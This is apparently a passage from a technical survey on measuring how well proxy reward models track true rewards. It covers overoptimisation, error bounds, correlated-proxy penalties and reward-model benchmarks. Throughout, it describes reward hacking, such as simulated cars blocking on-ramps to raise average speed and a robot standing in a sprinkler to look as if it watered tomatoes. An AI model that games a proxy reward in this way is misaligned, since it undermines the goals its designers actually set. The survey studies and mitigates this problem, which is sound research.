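Here $\pi_0$ is the original policy, and $\hat\pi$ and $\pi^*$ come from optimising the proxy and the gold model with the same settings. Despite its name, the ratio is the gain from optimising the proxy as a share of the gain from optimising the gold model, so higher is better and a useless proxy scores 0. The ratio can exceed 1 if training on the proxy works better than training on the gold model.

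Researchers have also used overoptimisation to judge the benchmarks that rank reward models. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, found that benchmarks that correlated extremely highly with the degree of overoptimisation correlated less with some kinds of downstream performance. They recommend using overoptimisation as a tool for designing benchmarks, not as the goal. One possible reason is the problem with drop height: a reward model can avoid overoptimisation without being very useful.

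The most recent study asks how far a given amount of data lets developers go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, model the true rewards of possible answers as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. With $M$ comparisons and a KL budget of $K$, they prove that the gain in true reward is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

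where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The expected maximum of $N$ normal draws grows like $\sqrt{2\log N}$, and both limits restrict how many answers a policy can effectively choose between. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers, and picking the best of $n$ uses a KL budget of about $\log n$. Aouad and colleagues conclude that the budget should grow like $\log(pM)$. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimisation.

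The tests of data size used a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons ($M$). For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, though $\sqrt{\log M}$ fit better in tests on the two larger proxies when the labels had no noise. Either way, peak gold score rises slowly with more data. Increasing the comparisons 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only 40%.

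The rule for setting the budget has less support. The experiments stopped at 8,192 answers per prompt, a KL divergence of about 8, while $\log M$ for the largest dataset is 12.6. The theorem also gives only an upper bound. The proof that this bound is nearly attainable uses a proxy that is the best possible estimate of the true reward from the data, and optimising such a proxy harder never lowers the expected true reward. The theory explains why improvement levels off, but not the fall in true reward that Gao and colleagues describe with $\beta$.

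### When the fall becomes a disaster

Drop height measures the loss from the peak, not how bad the result is. If the original policy earned 0.5, a fall from 0.9 to 0.6 still leaves the designers better off than when they started, while a fall of the same size from 0.55 to 0.25 leaves them much worse off.

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) defines catastrophe using two baselines. The higher one is the best expected result from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designers' wishes. An example of such a policy is a robot with an untrained network that falls over and lies there. The lower one is the best expected result when a highly capable agent maximises a reward function that contains no such information. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between the two.

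They argue that in complex environments, a sufficiently capable agent that pursues a fixed reward for outcomes will tend to fall below the threshold, unless the designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want. Random behaviour is safe under their conditions, because serious damage takes competence. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable, much as stopping near the peak of a Goodhart curve does.

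The argument depends on a wide gap between the two baselines, which exists only if most outcomes a powerful agent could bring about are bad. The delivery robot's world has no such gap, because optimising a randomly chosen reward would send the robot to a random corner of its square of policies, which on average is no worse than delivering at random.

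## Average error and correlation on a reference distribution

Average error is calculated from a sample of outputs from a fixed policy, usually the language model before training, using the proxy and true rewards for each output. Unlike Goodhart scores, it does not require optimising a policy against the proxy, so it takes little compute if true rewards are available. But training changes which outputs the policy gives, so any guarantee based on average error also has to account for how far the policy moves from the original.

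### Mean squared error

For a prompt $x$ and a base policy $\pi_0$, the mean squared error of a proxy is

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_0}\bigl[(\hat R(x,y)-R(x,y))^2\bigr]$$

In mean squared error, overrating an answer by 0.5 adds as much to the total as underrating it by 0.5. Shang and colleagues list it among the measures that treat every deviation as strictly harmful, which is true in the sense that no error improves the score. But the average weights each error by how often the base policy gives that answer, so an error on a very improbable answer barely affects the score.

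Mean squared error also counts some harmless differences. Adding 1 to every reward does not change how policies rank, but it gives a mean squared error of 1. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) avoids this problem by using the variance of the error, which is zero if the proxy is wrong by the same amount everywhere.

### Coverage and best-of-n

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, turn mean squared error into a limit on regret for best-of-n sampling. They need a second quantity, coverage, which compares the base policy with a better policy $\pi^*$:

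$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right]$$

If 10% of the base policy's answers are correct and $\pi^*$ gives the same correct answers in the same proportions but nothing else, every correct answer becomes ten times as likely and $C$ is 10. A larger $C$ means worse coverage. For rewards between 0 and 1 and a large enough $n$, the regret of best-of-n is, up to constant factors, at most

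$$\frac{C\log(1/\varepsilon)}{n}+\sqrt{n}\,\varepsilon$$

The first term falls as $n$ grows, because a larger sample is more likely to include an answer as good as those of $\pi^*$. The second term is the loss from relying on the proxy. Best-of-n can return an answer only if it is in the sample, so each answer is at most $n$ times as likely as under the base policy. The mean squared error on the chosen answers is therefore at most $n\varepsilon^2$, and the average error is at most the square root of this.

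Suppose the typical error $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and $C$ is 10. The theorem does not give the constant factors, so we set them to 1, and the values below show only the general scale.

| Answers sampled | First term | Second term | Bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| 440 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 1,000 | 0.05 | 0.32 | 0.36 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

At 10,000 answers the bound is useless, since regret can't exceed 1. Even at the best $n$, a proxy that is typically wrong by 1% of the range could lose about a third of that range. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that mean squared error may not be the tightest measure and that their bounds may be conservative. But they also construct cases where the regret of best-of-n grows like $\sqrt n\,\varepsilon$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

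Better algorithms can't remove the dependence on coverage. For any method of choosing answers and any achievable $C$ of at least 16, there is a case with coverage no worse than $C$ in which the regret is at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.01, this lower bound is 0.025 when $C$ is 100 and 0.25 when $C$ is 10,000. Two proxies with the same mean squared error can therefore have very different guarantees if their base policies differ.

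Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that matches this limit up to a constant. It makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far its score exceeds a threshold, instead of always taking the highest-scoring answer. This prevents any answer from becoming too much more likely than it was under the base policy. They tested it on Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, with up to 8,192 answers per problem. With a weak reward model, best-of-n lowered accuracy on primary-school maths problems by 5.6%, while the new algorithm raised it by 0.9%, a change within the margin of error. With the largest reward model, best-of-n raised accuracy by 13.1% and the new algorithm by 12.4%. The comparison gives the new algorithm an advantage, because Huang and colleagues tuned its main setting but did not tune $n$ for best-of-n.

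### High regret from a small average error

Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call the combination of low error and high regret an error-regret mismatch. They prove that a low enough expected error guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed level of error, some data distributions still allow high regret. Three possible answers are enough to show how this happens:

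| Answer | Share of base policy's answers | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | About half | 1 | 1 |
| Poor | About half | 0 | 0 |
| Rare | One in a million | 0 | 2 |

The mean squared error is only 0.000004. The answer with the highest proxy reward out of 10 has an average true reward of 0.999, and so does the highest out of 1,000. With a million answers per prompt, the sample includes the rare answer 63% of the time and the average true reward falls to 0.37. A policy that fully optimises the proxy always gives the rare answer and gets a true reward of 0.

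For this base policy, a mean squared error below about 0.000001 would have been safe, because the proxy could not have rated the rare answer above the good one. But if the rare answer were ten times rarer, both the error and the safe threshold would fall to a tenth, and full optimisation would still lose everything. A researcher is also unlikely to notice the problem by sampling. Even a sample of 100,000 labelled answers would have only a 10% chance of including the rare one, and without it the measured error would be zero.

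Fluri and colleagues also prove that regularisation, which penalises a policy for moving away from a reference policy, doesn't remove the mismatch. Suppose training subtracts the KL divergence from the base policy, with a coefficient of 1, and the proxy gives the rare answer 20 instead of 2. Always giving the rare answer incurs a penalty of $\log(1{,}000{,}000)$, or about 13.8, but earns 19 more proxy reward than the good answer. The best policy under this objective gives the rare answer 99.6% of the time, even though the proxy's mean squared error is only 0.0004.

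An alternative to the average error is the largest error on any answer. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a regret bound for best-of-n that depends on this largest error and stays finite as $n$ grows. In the example with a proxy reward of 2, the largest error is 2, which is a clear warning, but measuring it requires finding the rare answer first.

The example also assumes that training finds the rare answer. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model with a single prompt, that errors on answers that are improbable enough at the start have almost no effect on policy gradient training of any fixed length. The probability has to be very low, because the theorem's threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. Still, a rare and badly overrated answer is a bigger problem when sampling a million answers than when training briefly.

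### Correlation under a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, define a proxy by its correlation with the true reward. They argue that designers have ordinary behaviour in mind when they choose a reward, and that the reward is reasonable if it correlates with the true reward for that behaviour. An $r$-correlated proxy has a Pearson correlation of $r>0$ with the true reward over the states and actions that a base policy visits. The two rewards can differ by any amount elsewhere.

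One of Laidlaw and colleagues' examples is a traffic simulator in which a few autonomous cars drive among human drivers. The true reward falls as people's total commute time rises, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under human-like driving. When the researchers trained the autonomous cars to maximise average speed, the cars blocked the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway moved freely while the cars behind them on the ramps waited indefinitely.

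Laidlaw and colleagues define reward hacking as optimising a correlated proxy and ending up with less true reward than the base policy. Unlike drop height, this definition does not count a fall from the peak that still leaves the policy better than the base policy. They note that under an earlier definition, a proxy was unhackable only if it was equivalent to the true reward up to scaling.

Correlation doesn't change with scaling or constant offsets but, unlike EPIC, it does change with shaping. In the delivery example from the EPIC section, the true reward is 4 for going from the depot to the house. If a designer shapes this reward with a potential of 0 at the depot and −20 at the house, the shaped reward still orders all policies correctly. But its correlation with the true reward over the four possible steps is −0.70, so it doesn't qualify as a proxy under this definition.

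### The chi-squared penalty

The main theorem of Laidlaw and colleagues limits how much true reward optimisation can lose. It uses the chi-squared divergence between the occupancy measures of the new policy and the base policy, here scaled so that each adds up to 1:

$$\chi^2=\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\left[\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_{\pi_0}(s,a)}\right]-1$$

In the one-step case this is the coverage $C$ of the new policy, minus 1. Write $\Delta J$ and $\Delta\hat J$ for the gains in true and proxy return over the base policy, and $\sigma$ and $\hat\sigma$ for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. If the new policy visits nothing that the base policy never visits, then

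$$\frac{\Delta J}{\sigma}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta\hat J}{\hat\sigma}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

The proof rescales both rewards to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy. The part of the proxy that the true reward doesn't explain then has variance $1-r^2$. A new policy can exploit this part only by making some outcomes more common, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits how much the policy can gain that way.

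Based on the theorem, one could maximise the proxy return minus $\hat\sigma\sqrt{1-r^2}\sqrt{\chi^2}$. In the three-answer example with a proxy reward of 2, the correlation is 0.999992. For a policy that always gives the good answer, the theorem guarantees a gain of at least 0.498, and the actual gain is 0.5. For a policy that always gives the rare answer, the bound is a loss of up to 0.5, and the actual loss is 0.5. The best policy under the penalised objective gives the good answer more than 99.9% of the time.

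Chi-squared works better than KL here because it grows much faster as a policy concentrates on improbable answers. A policy that always gives the rare answer has a KL divergence of 13.8, but the square root of its chi-squared divergence is 1,000. If the penalty is this square root with a coefficient of 1, the rare answer's proxy reward would have to be about 1,000 to outweigh it. The mean squared error would then be about 1, which is large enough to be visible in the average.

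But the right penalty depends on $r$, and estimating $r$ raises the same sampling problem. A sample without the rare answer gives a correlation of exactly 1, and a designer who believed it would set the penalty to zero. Avoiding reward hacking also doesn't guarantee improvement. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where some policy is better under both rewards, but the lower bound on the gain can never rise above zero.

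### Experiments in five environments

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalty in the traffic simulator and four other settings:

- a pandemic simulator, where the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns;
- a simulator of patients with diabetes, where the proxy gives priority to reducing the cost of insulin;
- a language model, with a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward;
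- a small grid where a robot waters tomatoes, and the proxy also rewards it for standing in a sprinkler that makes all the tomatoes look watered.

In all five environments, the proxy was correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and optimising it without a penalty led to reward hacking. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, using the coefficient that worked best for each penalty. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

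| Environment | Base policy | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | – |
| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

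The usual penalty in RLHF compares the probabilities of actions, while the new one compares how often the policies reach each state and take each action. This matters most in glucose control, where a policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step stays close to the base policy in its actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that almost no penalty based only on action probabilities can guarantee an improvement in true reward. For a language model that gives one answer per prompt, the two comparisons are equivalent, so only switching from KL to chi-squared could help. The resulting difference, 16.94 against 16.81, is smaller than the variation between runs with the KL penalty.

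The chi-squared penalty helped much more in some environments than in others. It achieved about 85% of the possible improvement over the base policy in traffic and glucose, but only 11% in the pandemic simulator. In the tomato environment, training on the penalised proxy did better than training on the true reward, which Laidlaw and colleagues had included as an upper limit. The experiment changed both the reward and the penalty, so we can't tell whether the proxy's errors helped or whether staying near a sensible base policy made learning easier.

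Choosing the best coefficient also required the true reward, which designers wouldn't have in practice. In the language model experiment, even the "true" reward was a model that could be hacked with enough optimisation, so Laidlaw and colleagues didn't train on it.

### Preparing for the worst correlated reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, object that the earlier guarantee is weak in the worst case. They consider every true reward that has a correlation of $r$ with the proxy, and train the policy to do as well as possible under the worst of them. After both rewards are rescaled to mean 0 and variance 1 under the base policy, this means maximising

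$$r\,\hat J(\pi)-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-\hat J(\pi)^2}$$

Any such true reward is $r$ times the proxy plus a part uncorrelated with it. The first term is the policy's return from the proxy part, and the second is the most it can lose from the uncorrelated part. Subtracting $\hat J(\pi)^2$ excludes movement in the proxy's own direction, because the adversary cannot change that component of the true reward. Relative to the proxy return, the penalty's coefficient is $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$, compared with $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ in the earlier method. The two are close at $r=0.9$ (0.48 and 0.44) but far apart at $r=0.3$ (3.2 and 0.95).

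Liu and colleagues report better worst-case returns than the earlier method in the same environments, and true rewards that remain competitive. The first result is unsurprising, since their method optimises worst-case return. They also chose $r$ by worst-case return, which is useful in practice because it doesn't require the true reward.

They also found a fault in the original implementation. Both methods use a neural network to estimate how much more often the new policy visits each state and action than the base policy does. The original method trained this network too little, so its policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never had. More training greatly reduced this. Correlation doesn't limit the true reward for those states and actions, so the worst case there is unlimited. Liu and colleagues leave such trajectories out of their worst-case scores and separately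 report how common they are.

### From the best action to the full reward

A proxy has zero average error only if it gives the right reward on every output, which is more than many uses need. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) compares several levels of strictness for judging an inferred reward. It studies an observer who tries to infer a person's reward from their actions while the person is still learning what they like, such as a film service watching a new user try different genres.

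The weakest measure is the best-response distance. If $\hat a$ is the best action according to the observer's estimate, the distance for a single choice is

$$\max_a R(a)-R(\hat a)$$

Regret is the true reward lost by acting on an observer's estimate of the reward, and it is zero whenever the estimate identifies the best action. A stricter measure is the KL divergence between the Boltzmann-rational policies for the estimate and for the true reward. The strictest measures are the $L_2$ distance between the estimate and the true reward, and the largest error on any action. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add up each measure over time as the observer revises the estimate.

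The proxy from earlier ranks three outcomes A, C, B when the user prefers A, B, C. The true rewards for A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0, and the proxy rewards are 2, 0 and 1. The best-response distance is 0 because A has the highest reward under both. The KL divergence is 0.15 if the probabilities are proportional to $e^R$, and the largest error is 1. If the proxy instead added 5 to every true reward, the first two measures would be 0 and the largest error would be 5.

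How much an observer can learn depends on how the person behaves. If the person's average regret shrinks to zero, the observer can keep the average best-response distance low just by assuming the person's latest action is best. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee the same for the stricter measures. For example, somebody who has settled on thrillers may never show whether they prefer comedies to westerns. If the person instead converges to a Boltzmann policy, they keep choosing worse options at rates that reveal how much worse those options are. The observer can then estimate the whole reward function, apart from a constant, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a guarantee even for the largest error.

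## Ranking accuracy and reward model benchmarks

Mean squared error and correlation both require the true reward of every answer in the sample. Nobody can supply those numbers for most of what people want from a language model, but a person can usually say which of two answers is better. Ranking accuracy needs only these comparisons, which Shang and colleagues give as a main reason it became the standard measure for reward models.

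A test example has a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y^+$ and one or more rejected answers $y^-_1,\dots,y^-_K$. The ranking accuracy of a proxy is the share of test examples in which it scores the preferred answer above every rejected one:

$$\text{Acc}(\hat R)=\frac{1}{|\mathcal D|}\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-_1,\dots,\,y^-_K)\in\mathcal D}\mathbb 1\Bigl[\hat R(x,y^+)>\max_k \hat R(x,y^-_k)\Bigr]$$

Here $\mathcal D$ is the test set, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Random guessing is right 50% of the time with one rejected answer and 25% with three.

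The format of the test also affects which errors count. A proxy that ranks three outcomes A, C, B when the user prefers A, B, C gets two of the three pairs right, an accuracy of 67%. If the test is a single example in which A is the preferred answer and B and C are the rejected ones, the same proxy scores 100%.

Accuracy stays the same under any change that keeps the answers to each prompt in order. Such changes include the two kinds that are harmless for a language model, positive scaling and adding a constant for each prompt, so accuracy doesn't need a canonical form. But they also include changes that can matter. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the proxy gives them 0, 1.9 and 2. The proxy's accuracy is 100%. Always giving the middle answer is as good as tossing a coin between the best and the worst under the true reward, but almost twice as good under the proxy.

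### Three benchmarks

In 2024, Lambert and colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI released *RewardBench*, the first public benchmark for reward models. Its test examples are pairs of answers in four categories: Chat, Chat Hard, Safety and Reasoning. According to the paper, many rejected answers have a subtle but verifiable fault, such as a bug or an incorrect fact. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, count 2,985 prompts in the benchmark, some of which come from tests that developers also use on finished language models.

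Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, made a harder version with 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts come from people's conversations with AI models and had not appeared in public before. There are six domains:

- factuality (475 prompts);
- precise instruction following (160), such as answering without the letter u;
- mathematics (183);
- safety (450), which covers when to refuse a request and when to comply;
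- focus (495), where the rejected answers drift off the question;
- ties (102), where several answers are right, as with "Name a color of the rainbow".

In the first five domains, the proxy has to pick the one right answer out of four. In the ties domain, it has to score every right answer above every wrong one, and it earns extra credit if the gap between right and wrong answers is larger than the spread among the right ones. The spread matters because a proxy that rates "red" far above "green" when both are right would teach a language model to say "red" more strongly than it teaches it to be correct. The ties domain is the only part of the benchmark where the size of the scores matters as well as their order.

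Leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on the new benchmark than on the old one. The paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, and these are some of its best results, in per cent:

| Reward model | Average | Instructions | Mathematics | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.1 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 82.1 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 |
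| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 76.5 | 41.9 | 74.9 | 89.5 |

The last two are general language models that Malik and colleagues prompted to act as judges. Both date from 2025, so newer ones may well do better. The top reward model has only 8 billion parameters. All four score lowest on precise instruction following, even though a short program can check most such instructions.

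Scores on the two versions of the benchmark also agreed less for other developers' reward models than for the ones Malik and colleagues trained themselves. The researchers take this as a hint that developers had been tuning their models to the first version.

Frick and colleagues built the third benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from two kinds of label, human preference and correctness, which don't always agree. The preference part has 16,038 votes by 6,120 people on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two anonymous language models. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from five existing tests with checkable answers, and 32 sampled answers to each prompt.

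Athene-RM-70B, the best reward model in the 2024 paper, agreed with 66.6% of the votes and preferred the correct answer in 69% of pairs. An ensemble of language models acting as judges agreed with 68.6% of the votes. Some of the remaining third presumably reflects disagreement among voters, so a perfect score is not a realistic expectation.

### Does accuracy predict the result?

Accuracy on benchmarks predicts how well a reward model performs in best-of-n sampling. Malik and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter version of the language model Tulu 3 to generate 16 answers per prompt on seven tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. They then had each of 113 reward models pick the best answer. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on the seven tests. This is expected because best-of-n uses only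 the order of the scores. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n.

The results of reinforcement learning are less predictable from benchmark scores. Malik and colleagues trained the same language model with 17 of the reward models, using PPO, a common policy gradient method. Before this training, the language model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The reward models with the lowest benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 produced language models with about the same average, close to the 60.3 of a version trained on the same preference data without a reward model.

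That pattern held only for reward models that shared a lineage with the policy. Reward models built on a different language model, including some with the highest benchmark scores, often failed to improve the policy. Results were also worse when the reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe of a top reward model rather than use the model itself.

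Wen and colleagues ran a more controlled test, using each of their ten reward models in turn as the true reward and the other nine as proxies. They compared accuracy on the original RewardBench with the normalised drop ratio, the share of the possible gain that a proxy achieved. The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO, so accuracy explained about 57% of the variation for best-of-n and 41% for PPO. Proxies with similar accuracy could still give quite different results. The 90 pairs come from only ten models, which differ in how many of their training labels were wrong, but reward models in general differ in many more ways.

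Wen and colleagues also worked out what accuracy should predict if the proxy were the true reward plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. They solved their equations numerically, but the solution has a simple form:

$$\text{share of proxy gain that is real}=\sin^2\Bigl(\pi\bigl(\text{Acc}-\tfrac12\bigr)\Bigr)$$

At 75% accuracy, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in true reward, and at 90% about nine-tenths is. Some best-of-n results don't fit this curve. Wen and colleagues suggest that errors other than independent noise may explain these outliers.

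Measuring accuracy with five answers per prompt instead of two raised its rank correlation with the result from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-n and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. Both increases are smaller than the spread of the two-answer estimates. The spread itself shrank by more than half, which is a clearer benefit. If the number of answers in the test set is fixed, more answers per prompt are generally better than more prompts. If the number of human comparisons is fixed, extra answers per prompt still help for best-of-n but make no significant difference for PPO.

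The quality of the answers in each pair also mattered. For best-of-n, the most informative test pairs compared a middling answer with a poor one. For PPO, they compared one of the best answers with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further and the proxy has to distinguish between good answers.

### A check against 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues tested reward models by having people judge the language models trained with them. They chose nine reward models that did well on RewardBench. Each one scored 16 answers from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to each of 8,000 prompts, and the researchers paired its highest-scoring answer with a randomly chosen alternative. They trained a copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits a language model to preferences without a reinforcement learning loop. They then put the nine copies on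 Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, where users who didn't know which model they were reading cast 12,190 votes on the copies and three unmodified Llama models.

The original Llama scored 1178. The nine copies ranged from 1172 to 1216, and four of them scored slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. Larger reward models did not reliably rank higher. The one with 340 billion parameters came last, and a 7-billion-parameter model beat a 20-billion-parameter one from the same family.

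Accuracy on the human votes in PPE was the best predictor of these scores, with a correlation of 0.77. Measures of whether a reward model ranks whole language models correctly did worse, and some had a correlation near zero. The correlation rose to 0.80 when Frick and colleagues used a reward model's accuracy in its weaker categories rather than its average accuracy. They suggest that a policy can exploit any category where the reward model is weak.

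Scores on RewardBench, by contrast, correlated negatively with the votes. Frick and colleagues had picked the reward models from the top of that benchmark, so their scores covered a narrow range, which alone could produce a poor correlation. The 0.77 correlation is also uncertain. With nine models, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and accuracy on votes was the best of dozens of combinations of metric and category. DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, so the policy has less chance to find and exploit errors than with PPO.

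The more accurate of two reward models doesn't always produce the better language model, even where accuracy and results are correlated. Razin and colleagues cite three studies that observed this, including the one by Wen and colleagues and one by Chen and colleagues at the EMNLP conference in 2024.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

Razin and colleagues offer an explanation based on how policy gradient methods work. Leaving aside any KL penalty, the gradient for a prompt $x$ is

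$$\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi}\Bigl[\bigl(\hat R(x,y)-\bar R(x)\bigr)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\Bigr]$$

where $\bar R(x)$ is the policy's average proxy reward for that prompt. Answers that score above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely. If all the answers that the policy is likely to give have nearly the same score, every term is close to zero and the policy hardly moves, even if the tiny differences between the scores are all in the right direction.

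The relevant quantity is the reward variance, the variance of $\hat R(x,y)$ over answers drawn from the policy. It equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers, so it depends on how far apart the scores are, while accuracy depends only on their order.

For example, suppose a policy gives a good answer half the time and a poor answer half the time, and almost never gives a terrible one:

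| | True reward | Accurate proxy | Less accurate proxy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Poor answer | 0 | 0.98 | −1 |
| Terrible answer | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Ranking accuracy | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| Reward variance | 0.25 | 0.0001 | 1 |

If the policy has one adjustable parameter per answer and training takes very small steps, the time to get from 50% good answers to 90% is inversely proportional to the gap between the good and poor answers' scores. Training on the accurate proxy therefore takes 50 times as long as training on the true reward. Training on the less accurate proxy takes half as long as on the true reward, because its only ranking mistake involves an answer that rarely comes up.

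Multiplying the accurate proxy by 50 would restore the speed here. Razin and colleagues put all rewards on the same scale before comparing them, so that variance reflects how well a reward separates answers and not just its scale.

Their first theorem makes the argument general. The time needed to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to

$$\bigl(\text{average reward variance at the start of training}\bigr)^{-1/3}$$

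This holds for both the proxy reward and the true reward, and for any language model that produces its answers token by token. A small initial gradient isn't enough to prove it, because the gradient could grow quickly once training began. Razin and colleagues show that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives are also small, which rules out this rapid growth. The bound is loose in the example above, where the variance falls by a factor of 2,500 but the bound rises only about 14-fold.

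A second theorem shows that, for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward that makes progress arbitrarily slow and another that ranks almost every pair wrongly but makes progress quickly. The second reward scores one good answer far above all the others, so the order of the rest doesn't matter. The theorem assumes one parameter per answer and exact gradients, and neither assumption holds for real language models.

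A third theorem, under the same assumptions, shows that the best reward model depends on the policy. A proxy may separate the likely answers of one language model well but give those of another nearly identical scores. This could partly explain why reward models from another lineage did badly in the PPO experiments of Malik and colleagues. The theorem also means no single leaderboard can rank reward models correctly for every policy.

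### Testing the variance argument

In the main experiment, Razin and colleagues used a strong reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward and trained the language model Pythia-2.8B. They first trained five proxies on preferences that ArmoRM had labelled. The proxies differed in how many of their training prompts came with answers from Pythia; the rest came with answers from a public dataset, UltraFeedback. They also made a compressed version of the true reward, which keeps all answers in the same order but moves their scores closer together.

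| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on Pythia's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy, 100% Pythia answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy, 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| Proxy, 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy, 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| Proxy, 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

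Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the proxies raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on Pythia's answers and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

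These correlations rest on about half a dozen rewards, and the negative ones depend heavily on the compressed reward, which has perfect accuracy by construction. Variance and accuracy on Pythia's answers rank the five ordinary proxies in the same order, so we can't determine from those five which of the two mattered. The evidence for variance comes mainly from the compressed reward and the true reward. The five proxies do show a problem with benchmarks, though, because the one with the highest accuracy on UltraFeedback had the lowest accuracy on Pythia's own answers. Razin and colleagues found that proxies like this worked poorly for training.

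High variance doesn't ensure a high true reward either. In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four publicly available reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The lowest-scoring one had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but because it was inaccurate, the true reward did not rise to match. The reward model that gave the highest true reward varied by language model and was not always the most accurate.

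Accuracy also becomes more important as training goes on. When policies were trained on a proxy, their true reward levelled off sooner than when they were trained on the true reward, and it could eventually fall. Training on more accurate rewards typically achieved the same true reward with a smaller KL divergence from the original policy. Shang and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the variance paper, have since proposed versions of accuracy that do not penalize some errors.

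### Ranking whole trajectories

Outside language models, a reward usually applies to single steps, while people find it easier to compare whole trajectories. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient extends ranking accuracy to whole trajectories. If there are no ties, it is 1 less than twice the pairwise accuracy, so a coefficient of 0.8 means that 90% of trajectory pairs are in the right order.

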